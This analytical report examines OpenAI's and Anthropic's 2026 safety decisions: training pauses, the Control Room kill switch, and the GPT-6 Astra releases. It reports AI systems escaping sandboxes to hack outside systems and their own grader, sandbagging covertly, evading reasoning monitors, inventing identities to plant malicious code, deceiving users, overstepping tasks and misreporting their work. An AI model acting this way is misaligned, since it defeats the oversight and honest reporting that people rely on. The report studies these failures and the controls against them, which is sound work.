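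The safety case still had some value. Once OpenAI knew that the assumption about the network was false, any other run that relied on the same restrictions had also lost part of its justification. That is a good reason to stop those runs even if nothing has gone wrong in them yet. Without a written argument, managers could more easily have treated the incident as one model's misbehaviour.

OpenAI set two conditions for resuming training: confirming that it had closed the gap and doing more red-teaming (attacking its own systems to find weaknesses). Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company used a vast amount of computing power to run AI agents that looked for holes in its training environments. OpenAI had kept a few connections to outside services after July, for tasks such as logging and authentication. The agents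 found vulnerabilities in almost every service that gave them limited internet access.

The red-teaming changed the terms on which work resumed. OpenAI repaired the original gap and also barred all internet access during frontier training until it thinks its safeguards are adequate. In November, OpenAI wrote that the July incident had shown why it should not rely on sandboxing, the isolation of a model from other systems, as its only protection. But it still relies heavily on isolation during training, because it cannot yet be confident that an unfinished model is aligned.

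The ban applies only during training. Once staff begin to use a model for practical work, it may have access to the wider internet, Slack, and the company's code and internal infrastructure. OpenAI then relies more on alignment and live monitoring, so wrongly judging the model to be aligned becomes much more dangerous.

### Safety cases for every job and a way to stop them

On 28 September, while the halt was still in force, OpenAI published guidelines on what a safety case for reinforcement learning should contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that companies should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it did not think it could yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

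According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines recommend testing the isolation repeatedly with partly trained versions of the model and keeping records that an agent cannot alter. They also recommend hiding a model's written reasoning from the automated graders that reward it, so that the model does not learn to evade monitoring. Google also tried to avoid this risk with Gemini 4 Argon.

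OpenAI also recommended tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, and blocking work when set thresholds are exceeded. Such thresholds would genuinely constrain training if they were fixed before a run and applied to its results. The guidelines do not cover the release of models or their use inside the company.

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that every research job in which a model acts as an agent must be linked to an approved safety case. Each job has an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone orders a job to stop, it stops receiving output from the model within 35 seconds.

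Control Room is a good answer to September's failed automatic stop because it does not depend on each researcher's code to shut itself down properly. If Control Room fails, it blocks all research jobs connected to it. OpenAI has therefore accepted that a technical fault in a safety system can interrupt capability work.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only when a person or a monitoring system decides to stop the job. If staff again took two and a half hours to decide, the job would run for that long plus 35 seconds. CIOL adds that OpenAI has not disclosed independent tests of the system or how often it has stopped a job. There is also no evidence that Control Room was ready by 1 October, so it should count as a reform that followed the pause, not as a condition for ending it.

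The requirement for an approved safety case could matter more than the speed of the switch, because it applies before anything goes wrong. Its effect will depend on who approves the cases and whether they ever reject one. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi doubted that the September plan would be enough but thought OpenAI would be "miles ahead" of current practice if it fully implemented the plan.

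### What the 20 per cent measures

OpenAI estimated in August that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. Inference means running a model to produce output, which happens both when a customer asks a question and during reinforcement learning.

An invented example shows how small or large this could be. Suppose a company uses 100 units of computing power. It spends 60 on answering customers, 25 on running models in research and 15 on other work, such as updating the models' weights. If it monitors 20 of the 25 research units, the overhead is

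0.20 × 20 = 4 units,

or 4 per cent of the original total. If it monitored all the customers' use as well, at the same rate, the overhead would be 0.20 × 80 = 16 units.

OpenAI did not say in August how much of its computing it was monitoring. Its new rule covered training and evaluation that used tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of Astra with tools. By November it was monitoring most internal and external deployments, so the total cost of monitoring has probably risen. The percentage may have changed too, and OpenAI had warned that it varied a lot from job to job.

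The effect on research also depends on whether OpenAI can get more chips. If it can, it pays for a fifth more computing and does the same amount of monitored work. If it has only the original 20 units for that work and its monitoring, it can do 20 ÷ 1.2 = 16.7 units of work, a loss of one sixth.

The estimate leaves out engineers' time, delayed runs and alignment research. It cannot show that the monitoring works, and it is unrelated to the 20 per cent that OpenAI promised for alignment in 2023. OpenAI said in August that it was also increasing the computing power it uses to study how its models reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

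Still, a permanent overhead is in one way better evidence than a pause. OpenAI can try to make up the time lost to a pause, but it has to pay for monitoring in every monitored job, and the cost grows as it runs more of them.

### Whether the framework required the pauses

OpenAI's explanations of why it paused are hard to reconcile. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It would slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the Preparedness Framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 18 August it told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on 1 September it wrote that it had paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident to harden its infrastructure.

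OpenAI stopped the first research jobs immediately after the July incident, before it had reached its conclusion about Astra, so the framework's rule for Critical models cannot explain that step. The rule does explain the slowdown on Astra, which began before OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that the model had crossed the threshold.

The two-week pause probably had both causes. It stopped some of Astra's training, but also other frontier training that the rule for Critical models would not have covered. In September, OpenAI paused training because an assumption in a safety case had failed, not because a model had crossed a capability threshold.

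Astra, the first model OpenAI placed at the Critical level, had no part in the July incident. The models that compromised another company's systems had not been classed as Critical, so OpenAI's rule on halting development did not apply to them. The framework is mainly about what a model can do, but the harm in July also depended on what the models were inclined to do and how well OpenAI had contained them.

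OpenAI seems to have drawn a similar conclusion, since it wrote in August that it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the existing framework. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework because it was out of date. OpenAI described the change more mildly, but it was admitting that the rules it had written in advance did not cover everything that had made it pause training.

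The framework may still have mattered, since without it OpenAI might have repaired its test environments and carried on with Astra at full speed. But the incident probably led OpenAI to pause more training than it otherwise would have, and may also have prompted it to address the gaps in its monitoring.

### Repairs or restraint

All this can be read as ordinary security repair. Any company whose software had broken into another firm would shut down the affected systems, then find and fix the flaw before starting again. Isolation, fewer permissions and better logs are standard security measures. Another break-in could have frightened customers and led to lawsuits, so even a company that wanted only to build stronger models quickly would have had good reason to stop.

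This reading explains a lot of what OpenAI did, particularly the first halt in July. It explains the demand for alignment evidence less well, because a company can repair a network without studying how its next model behaves. It also doesn't easily explain why OpenAI said it would not resume training the model from the September incident, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* reports. The existing reward signal had correctly penalised that model's behaviour, and a repaired network would have let the run continue.

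A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the July incident had started a broader shift in how AI companies think about building larger systems safely. Dan Shipper, who runs the company Every, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that researchers were worried because the problem seemed more widespread and longer-lasting than they had first thought. If they were right, a two-week repair could not have solved it.

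Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) treated the August pause as a concession in a contest with Anthropic, but noted that neither company was stopping. Anthropic had just argued, citing a 186-page risk report, that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. OpenAI kept its largest run on hold for another ten days after announcing the pause, knowing that Anthropic, its closest rival, did not intend to pause.

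### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote in August that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". On 30 November it mentioned the September pause again, this time giving the resulting competitive disadvantage as a reason for common industry standards, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). It said it had to make such choices without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

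OpenAI gave no figure for the cost on either occasion, and it had a reason to emphasise the sacrifice because it was asking rivals to accept the same limits. But the loss was probably real. Expensive chips did less frontier training, engineers rebuilt research systems instead of improving models, and the company discarded at least one run. OpenAI may have used some of the idle chips to serve customers or do safety work, which would have reduced the waste but not restored the lost research time.

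OpenAI's quick restart limits how much it can have sacrificed by pausing. The two-week pause and the 11-day halt covered different work and total 25 days. In August, Forkast quoted Mia Glaese, who leads OpenAI's alignment work, as saying that the company was "very far from everything running back to normal". The largest run restarted within days of that report. Other runs remained on hold, so Glaese may still have been right about everything else, but the most important piece of capability work was among the first to resume.

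A quick restart is acceptable if the repairs are finished, and OpenAI had enough engineers and computing power to do in weeks what might take a smaller company months. The September incident is the main reason to doubt that OpenAI had finished the repairs in August. OpenAI set the requirements for restarting and judged that it had met them, and its account of the August restart mentions no outside reviewer. An outside reviewer might have questioned why training systems that were supposed to be offline were still connected to the internet.

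Capability work also continued throughout. In August OpenAI continued smaller training runs, and the pause it described covered reinforcement learning, not pretraining. The September halt applied only to its most capable models. According to thezvi, these did not include GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI was then preparing to release. The halt therefore delayed future models more than it threatened current sales.

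The pauses changed what OpenAI trained and when, which is better evidence about its priorities than a delayed release would be. OpenAI lost research time and at least one training run, though nobody outside the company can say how much they were worth. It already had its rule for Critical models, but it wrote most of the conditions for restarting during the pauses. It accepted the delays while Anthropic declined to pause, so competition did not simply override safety, but no pause lasted long enough to test how much more OpenAI would have given up. Smaller runs and work on other models continued during the pauses. Together, the answers to the five questions are strong evidence that OpenAI reordered its priorities within training, but not that it replaced capability-first development, because it remained free to decide when the evidence was good enough to restart.

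## OpenAI's release decisions on GPT-6 Astra, 6.1 and 6.2

OpenAI also decides for itself when a model is safe enough to sell. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, announced on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Each model was better than the one before in some respects and worse in others, so comparing the three decisions can help show whether OpenAI held its models to a fixed standard or weighed each one's gains against its faults.

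### What the framework requires

Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it would make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it would open a new one. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it would kill or badly injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The table gives the rules for cybersecurity, which determined how OpenAI handled Astra.

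| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and use of important flaws | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal |
| Development | Strong security controls | Halt until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard, then keep the risk sufficiently low |
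| Large-scale internal use | Safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk, whatever the plans for release |
| Release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk |

In 2025, OpenAI had not decided what its Critical standard, the most demanding part of the framework, would contain, as the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out at the time. OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, eleven days after warning that Astra might have reached that level, OpenAI still described the update as future work. It had meanwhile set stricter controls for Astra, so it was not ignoring the rule, but it was still writing the standard while Astra awaited release.

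The Safety Advisory Group reads one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose stronger ones or a more limited release. OpenAI tells the group to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can do so without the group, so its members cannot hold up a release by failing to agree.

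### The competitor clause

Before April 2025, OpenAI said it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The revised framework has no such limit and allows OpenAI to release a model rated High if it has enough safeguards. OpenAI had a fair argument for part of this change. It had been checking whether safeguards worked by rerunning capability tests on the protected model, and it came to think this was a poor method.

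The revision also introduced the competitor clause, which lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires OpenAI to rigorously confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

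Fortune took the clause to mean that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. The conditions make that harder, but they still let OpenAI loosen its safeguards considerably. In the earlier illustration's units, if a rival sold a model with 25 units of remaining risk, OpenAI could raise its own limit from 10 to 24 and still be more protective than the rival. The condition on overall risk might prevent this, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

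Rivals can also affect a decision when OpenAI does not invoke the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk" from dangerous models that other companies have already deployed. OpenAI does not have to disclose how much weight this received, whereas invoking the clause requires a public announcement. OpenAI made no such announcement in its safety statements of 1 and 3 September. It defended Astra's release on the strength of its own safeguards.

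### Astra's 27 days from warning to launch

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It immediately paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security requirements. By 10 August, Axios reported, the company was also saying that it would eventually release Astra, so the remaining question was when and how.

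OpenAI confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the strongest evidence for it. Experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used browser and the goal of breaking into it, then supervised without offering ideas. After 29 hours Astra had a working attack on a version that lacked some of the usual defences, and after another 12 it had adapted the attack to the official release. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to take over a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

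Irregular, a security company that tested Astra for OpenAI, found that the model solved 86 of 226 difficult challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and OpenAI could have cited that result to keep Astra at High. OpenAI instead put the model in the stricter category, which is good evidence that it took the threshold seriously.

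Its safeguards began with training the model to refuse. On a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 per cent, according to OpenAI. The share that got through therefore fell from 41 to 8.5 per cent. This is a large improvement, though an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be

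1 − 0.915^10 ≈ 0.59.

Real attempts are not independent, and OpenAI chose these requests to be hard, so 59 per cent is not an estimate of how often attackers succeed. The calculation still shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. OpenAI added classifiers that can interrupt an answer as the model produces it, stricter treatment of suspicious accounts, and live monitoring for the model's own misbehaviour when customers use it with tools.

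OpenAI also tested the whole system for jailbreaks. One measured part of its automated search used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip. The search found new jailbreaks, and OpenAI added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria.

OpenAI released the model to enterprise cybersecurity clients first, while many paying subscribers had to wait, ZURB reported. Altman apologised for a "messy rollout", so some of the wait was probably accidental. But OpenAI deliberately limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first, then widened access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders whose identity it has checked.

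For everyone else, the model was much less useful for this work. Astra completed 2.4 per cent of requests to build a demonstration attack under its normal safeguards, compared with 92 per cent under Daybreak Blue. OpenAI was mostly continuing an existing restriction, since GPT-5.6 Sol had completed only 5 per cent under normal safeguards. The loss of usefulness was clearer in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models for biological risks, found that Astra answered 95.3 per cent of harmless requests, down from 99 per cent, while it refused more of the dangerous ones.

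### Why harder-to-read reasoning did not stop the release

OpenAI's monitors depend partly on a model's chain of thought. On launch day, OpenAI acknowledged in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's chain of thought was less informative than its predecessor's. Astra wrote down less of its reasoning, was less likely to include anything incriminating, and had much more control over what it wrote.

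In one set of tests, OpenAI told models to follow an odd rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters. When the reasoning was about a thousand tokens long, Astra followed the rule 60.9 per cent of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1 per cent. When OpenAI told Astra to think about something other than the question, it described a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the right answer. The UK's AI Security Institute found that, without writing out any reasoning, Astra could solve mathematics problems that take a person about 31 minutes, compared with under 4 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training.

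The most worrying result concerns sandbagging, when a model deliberately does badly on a test. OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on questions about dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's deliberate wrong answers, but nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that sandbagged covertly. The Preparedness Framework uses capability tests to decide which rules apply, so a model that sandbagged undetected could avoid the rules altogether.

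Some evidence was also reassuring. Monitors that saw Astra's actions as well as its reasoning caught almost all of its attempts at sabotage in the main tests. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent text. Most of the failures came after OpenAI had told the model to evade detection. In one test, however, OpenAI told Astra only that a monitor was reading its reasoning, and Astra wrote much less and became harder to catch.

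None of this could block the release automatically, because the framework has no threshold for how readable a model's reasoning must be. It lists five kinds of argument that a model will not cause severe harm on its own, including good alignment, reliable oversight and restricted access, and requires only that one or more of them cover each plausible danger. With oversight weaker, OpenAI relied on alignment, which it called "the main lever for avoiding misalignment harm", and said Astra's better alignment results made it confident in releasing the model.

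Those results were much better than GPT-5.6 Sol's. In tests where a safety check had rejected an action, Astra never tried to get round the decision, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 5 per cent of them. After other kinds of warning, Astra looked for a way round in 19 per cent of tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 64 per cent. In a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, the monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses for serious misbehaviour and 73 of its predecessor's.

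OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by judging the chain of thought, so a model that writes down less of what it is doing may receive fewer flags even if it behaves no better. Tests that check whether a model got round a barrier avoid this problem, but a model may behave well in them because it recognises the test. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that in about half of samples at the highest reasoning setting, Astra said it suspected it was being tested. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

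Outside testers also found behaviour that closely resembled the summer's incidents. The AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where the internet seemed to be available by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise, in some cases writing malicious code for an open-source project and inventing identities to get the code accepted. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, this happened in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often suspected that the environment was fake, so it is unclear whether it would have done the same to a real project.

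Transformer, a publication on AI policy, called the release irresponsible because OpenAI knew its best evidence of alignment was questionable. It quoted the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thought the fall of specific faults to almost zero suggested that OpenAI had suppressed them without fixing their causes. OpenAI built several of the tests after Astra's training had finished, and says it did not train the model on imitations of the Hugging Face incident, which partly answers the criticism. But two of its own researchers also said publicly that they were very worried about Astra, one because he thought there was no good substitute for readable reasoning.

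OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said at the launch that the company would not accept a decline in its ability to monitor alignment "beyond a certain level" and would "withhold scaling until we can regain enough confidence". Because this promise covers training, it goes further than most release rules. OpenAI's written version, however, allows a further decline if the company finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

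Neither version gives a number for the limit. Transformer asked what the limit could be if Astra had not already reached it, a fair question, since OpenAI had just measured a steep decline and released the model. OpenAI could have set a number using one of several measures, such as the share of deliberate failures a monitor must catch. Without a number, it can decide where the limit lies after it sees the next model's results.

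### GPT-6.1 Astra and the October release that did not happen

At the September launch, OpenAI's Amelia Glaese said the company had taken "a lot of care" to teach Astra to stay within what the user intended, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Less than four weeks later, OpenAI shelved Astra's successor because it was worse than Astra at staying within those limits.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding agent, in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, did not always accurately report what it had done, and sometimes went beyond its task without asking. It also tried to use outside tools in unsafe ways, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut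 After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision by saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model had fallen short on staying within scope and authorisation, and on how it reported its work to users. But it had improved on what Jain called "model laziness", including giving up when a task became hard.

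The improvement and the fault may have had the same source. OpenAI had traced most misbehaviour in coding to overeagerness to finish the task and a loose reading of instructions, according to the GPT-6 Astra system card. A model that gives up less easily will also push past barriers it should respect more often. If the two did share a source, OpenAI could not simply remove the fault and keep the improvement, and by withholding the model it gave up something customers wanted. Persistence is most valuable in harder work with less supervision, which GPT-6.1 Astra was meant to handle.

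Commercial motives could still explain the decision. Customers do not want a model that misreports its own work, and OpenAI had good reason to fear another incident. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, another of its models had entered an Australian health database, and training of its most capable models was halted on the day it announced the decision. A firm that attends to whichever goal is in trouble would have been especially careful that week.

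OpenAI had already planned the release and cancelled it one day before its annual developer conference, a bad time to have no new flagship model. It did launch the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol there, according to Webtekno's *OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra ve GPT-6.2 Sol Modellerini ChatGPT ve Codex’e Getirdi*. OpenAI reportedly planned to train the same base model further. If so, it lost time and some later training but kept the results of the expensive pretraining.

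OpenAI lost ground to competitors while it kept GPT-6.1 Astra off the market. By mid-November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had overtaken GPT-6 Astra on some coding tests, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had passed it on a combined index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, according to Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026). OpenAI published no scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so nobody outside the company knows whether the model would have kept it ahead.

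### GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 50 days after it shelved 6.1. The new model scored 62 on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Carbon's 60 and behind Fable 5.2's 65. OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that the two new models did only about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of its alignment tests, though they took fewer improper actions in simulated office work.

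They did worse on two tests. They more often failed to tell the user about an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI says extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Honest reporting therefore depends on the product built around the model, and a customer who builds a different product on the same model may not get the benefit.

The readability of the model's reasoning had not clearly recovered either. According to thezvi's review of the new system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. It was the first flagship OpenAI released after Pachocki promised a limit. OpenAI never published that limit, so outsiders cannot check whether the further decline on some tests crossed it.

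Like GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and it became OpenAI's first public model to reach the High threshold in AI self-improvement, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). A model reaches that threshold when it helps OpenAI's researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

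InfoCity reports that OpenAI widened its monitoring and tightened its filters in response to the models' risk levels. For self-improvement, the framework requires only strong security controls at the High level. It sets no extra condition for release and does not limit how much OpenAI uses the model in its own research. That is a weak response to this danger, because a model that speeds up AI research has most of its effect inside the company. OpenAI intended High as an early warning, by which point it should already have made progress on safety and security, so the main test is whether the company halts at Critical.

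### Whether the standard existed before the decision

OpenAI had published part of the standard it applied when it stopped GPT-6.1 Astra. An appendix to its Preparedness Framework lists lying to a user and trying to escape a container as examples of evidence that a model does not follow instructions reliably. But OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative and did not publish how much dishonesty or overreach would be too much, and Jain mentioned a "bar" without specifying it.

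OpenAI may have used the previous model as its standard for deciding whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which adds that the report did not name the evaluations. But OpenAI cannot have had a strict rule against releasing a model that did worse than its predecessor, since it released two others that had.

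| Model | Better than the model before | Worse than the model before | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Respecting restrictions, honesty about its work, resisting jailbreaks | Readable reasoning | Released after a delay, with limits on cyber work |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Persistence on hard tasks | Staying within scope, honesty about its work | Withheld |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (compared with GPT-6 Astra) | Improper actions in office work | Mentioning obstacles, evading monitors in some tests | Released |

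All three decisions fit a looser rule, that a model's alignment should not get worse overall. Under that rule, OpenAI would be trading one kind of safety against another, which is more defensible than trading safety against revenue. Some trade-offs of this kind are probably unavoidable, because a company that runs dozens of tests will nearly always find one on which a new model does slightly worse. But the rule depends on how much weight each test gets, and if nobody fixes the weights beforehand, managers under pressure from rivals can give most weight to the tests their model passed.

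OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because of how it reported its work to users, then released GPT-6.2 Astra although it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. OpenAI may have applied the same standard both times. GPT-6.1 Astra may have been far more dishonest than GPT-6.2 Astra, and it also tended to exceed its authority, which was a separate and probably more serious fault. GPT-6.2 Astra had improved in that area, at least in office work. Alternatively, OpenAI may have lowered the standard in November, eight days after Anthropic released Fable 5.2.

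OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing GPT-6.1 Astra's results. Readers could compare them with GPT-6 Astra's, because in September OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests and published that model's scores on the new versions. California's law would not require OpenAI to publish the results, because a company must publish its risk assessments only by the time it releases a model. Outsiders therefore learn least about the models a company considers too unsafe to sell, even though those results would be the most useful for working out what standard it applies.

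Safety concerns clearly changed what OpenAI released. It delayed and restricted GPT-6 Astra, and it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra shortly before the planned release. The cancellation probably left OpenAI without a better flagship for several weeks, though the company gave no figure for the delay. The Critical threshold existed beforehand, but OpenAI wrote the matching safeguards during the case and never published the bar that GPT-6.1 Astra missed. It withheld that model as competition grew, but outsiders can't tell whether it held GPT-6.2 Astra to the same bar. Capability work continued through GPT-6.1 Sol and a stronger flagship seven weeks later. This is some of the best evidence in any of the cases that a company gave safety more weight in its releases, but it doesn't show that safety replaced capability-first development, because only OpenAI can see the bar it applied.

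## Anthropic's delayed training run and staff transfers, autumn 2026

Anthropic's main delay in autumn 2026 came before pretraining had begun, whereas OpenAI had already trained GPT-6.1 Astra when it decided not to sell it. Anthropic also moved staff from capability teams to safety work. In August, it had argued that it did not need to pause as long as its safeguards held, although it had just raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment.

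### Why Amodei wanted to slow down

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive announced a different position in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that investing in risk prevention was no longer enough, and that companies also had to improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that prevention could keep up.

His first reason was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this process speeds up capability research more than safety research, a company can spend more on safety every year and still understand its newest models less well.

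Some outside evidence supports the claim about speed. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year before. The estimate came from METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff. It applies to models' performance on clearly specified tasks, and METR's researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the increase, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Anthropic's own threshold for automated research also requires a doubling, but from a different starting point and on a broader measure of progress, so METR's estimate does not show that Anthropic has crossed it.

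Amodei's second reason was the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents had also tried to hack the system that graded them. The damage was small, but he feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Milder incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic, so he thought every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to them.

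Amodei had thought slowing down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. Current models have these faults, so researchers can study them directly. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* lists four uses he proposed for the extra time: alignment, interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), better testing, and fixing weaknesses in operations such as monitoring and isolating models. This is a good answer to the old objection, but it also means a delay is worth little unless the company assigns people to this work.

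He used "pacing" to mean that companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators would confirm they had done so. He did not propose to halt training. He also suggested checkpoints, at which developers would need evidence of specific safety properties before taking a model that had reached a defined capability any further. These resemble the commitment to pause that Anthropic had withdrawn in February, but would also apply to its rivals.

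In September, Anthropic promised to take one of his three steps on its own, which was to admit embedded evaluators. The other two required coordination, first among companies in democratic countries and then between governments. thezvi concluded from Anthropic's October prospectus that the company would not do the rest of the pacing by itself. The training delay went somewhat beyond that.

Anthropic also faced resignations over safety that September. Amodei did not give them as a reason, but they may have mattered, because he says many of the company's recruits joined for its responsible practices. A company that attracts researchers this way has a commercial reason to keep those who are worried about safety.

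### What Anthropic changed

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced the actions the company was taking itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls them "first steps" towards following the law he would like to see.

| Action | Terms |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of the next model | Start moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied with safety by then. |
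| Staff | Dozens of technical employees have moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others are following. |
| Computing clusters | Anthropic has begun to require tightly restricted clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. |
| Use of new models in research | For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it to make future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. |
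| Release | Anthropic is holding back some newer models from general release until its protections against misuse improve. |

The last item received less attention than the training delay, although *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) led with it. Pausing releases could cost Anthropic more than the training delay in the short term, since a finished model can earn money immediately. But Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2 three weeks before the announcement, so it still had a new flagship model to sell.

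Amodei said that no security incident, nor any credible concern about one, had prompted the training delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company had decided to require better weight protection and better alignment before training its next generation of models. OpenAI, by contrast, paused training after its own models had escaped their restrictions. Because Anthropic slowed down before an accident of its own, its delay is harder to explain as merely a response to a safety failure, although it was partly reacting to OpenAI's accident.

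Much of the work also protects Anthropic's business. The restricted clusters make it harder to steal the weights, which are the company's most valuable property. Anthropic plans to move more research into similar environments to protect its secret methods. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, as any software company would want to do. Amodei considers that number typical of what AI is uncovering across the industry.

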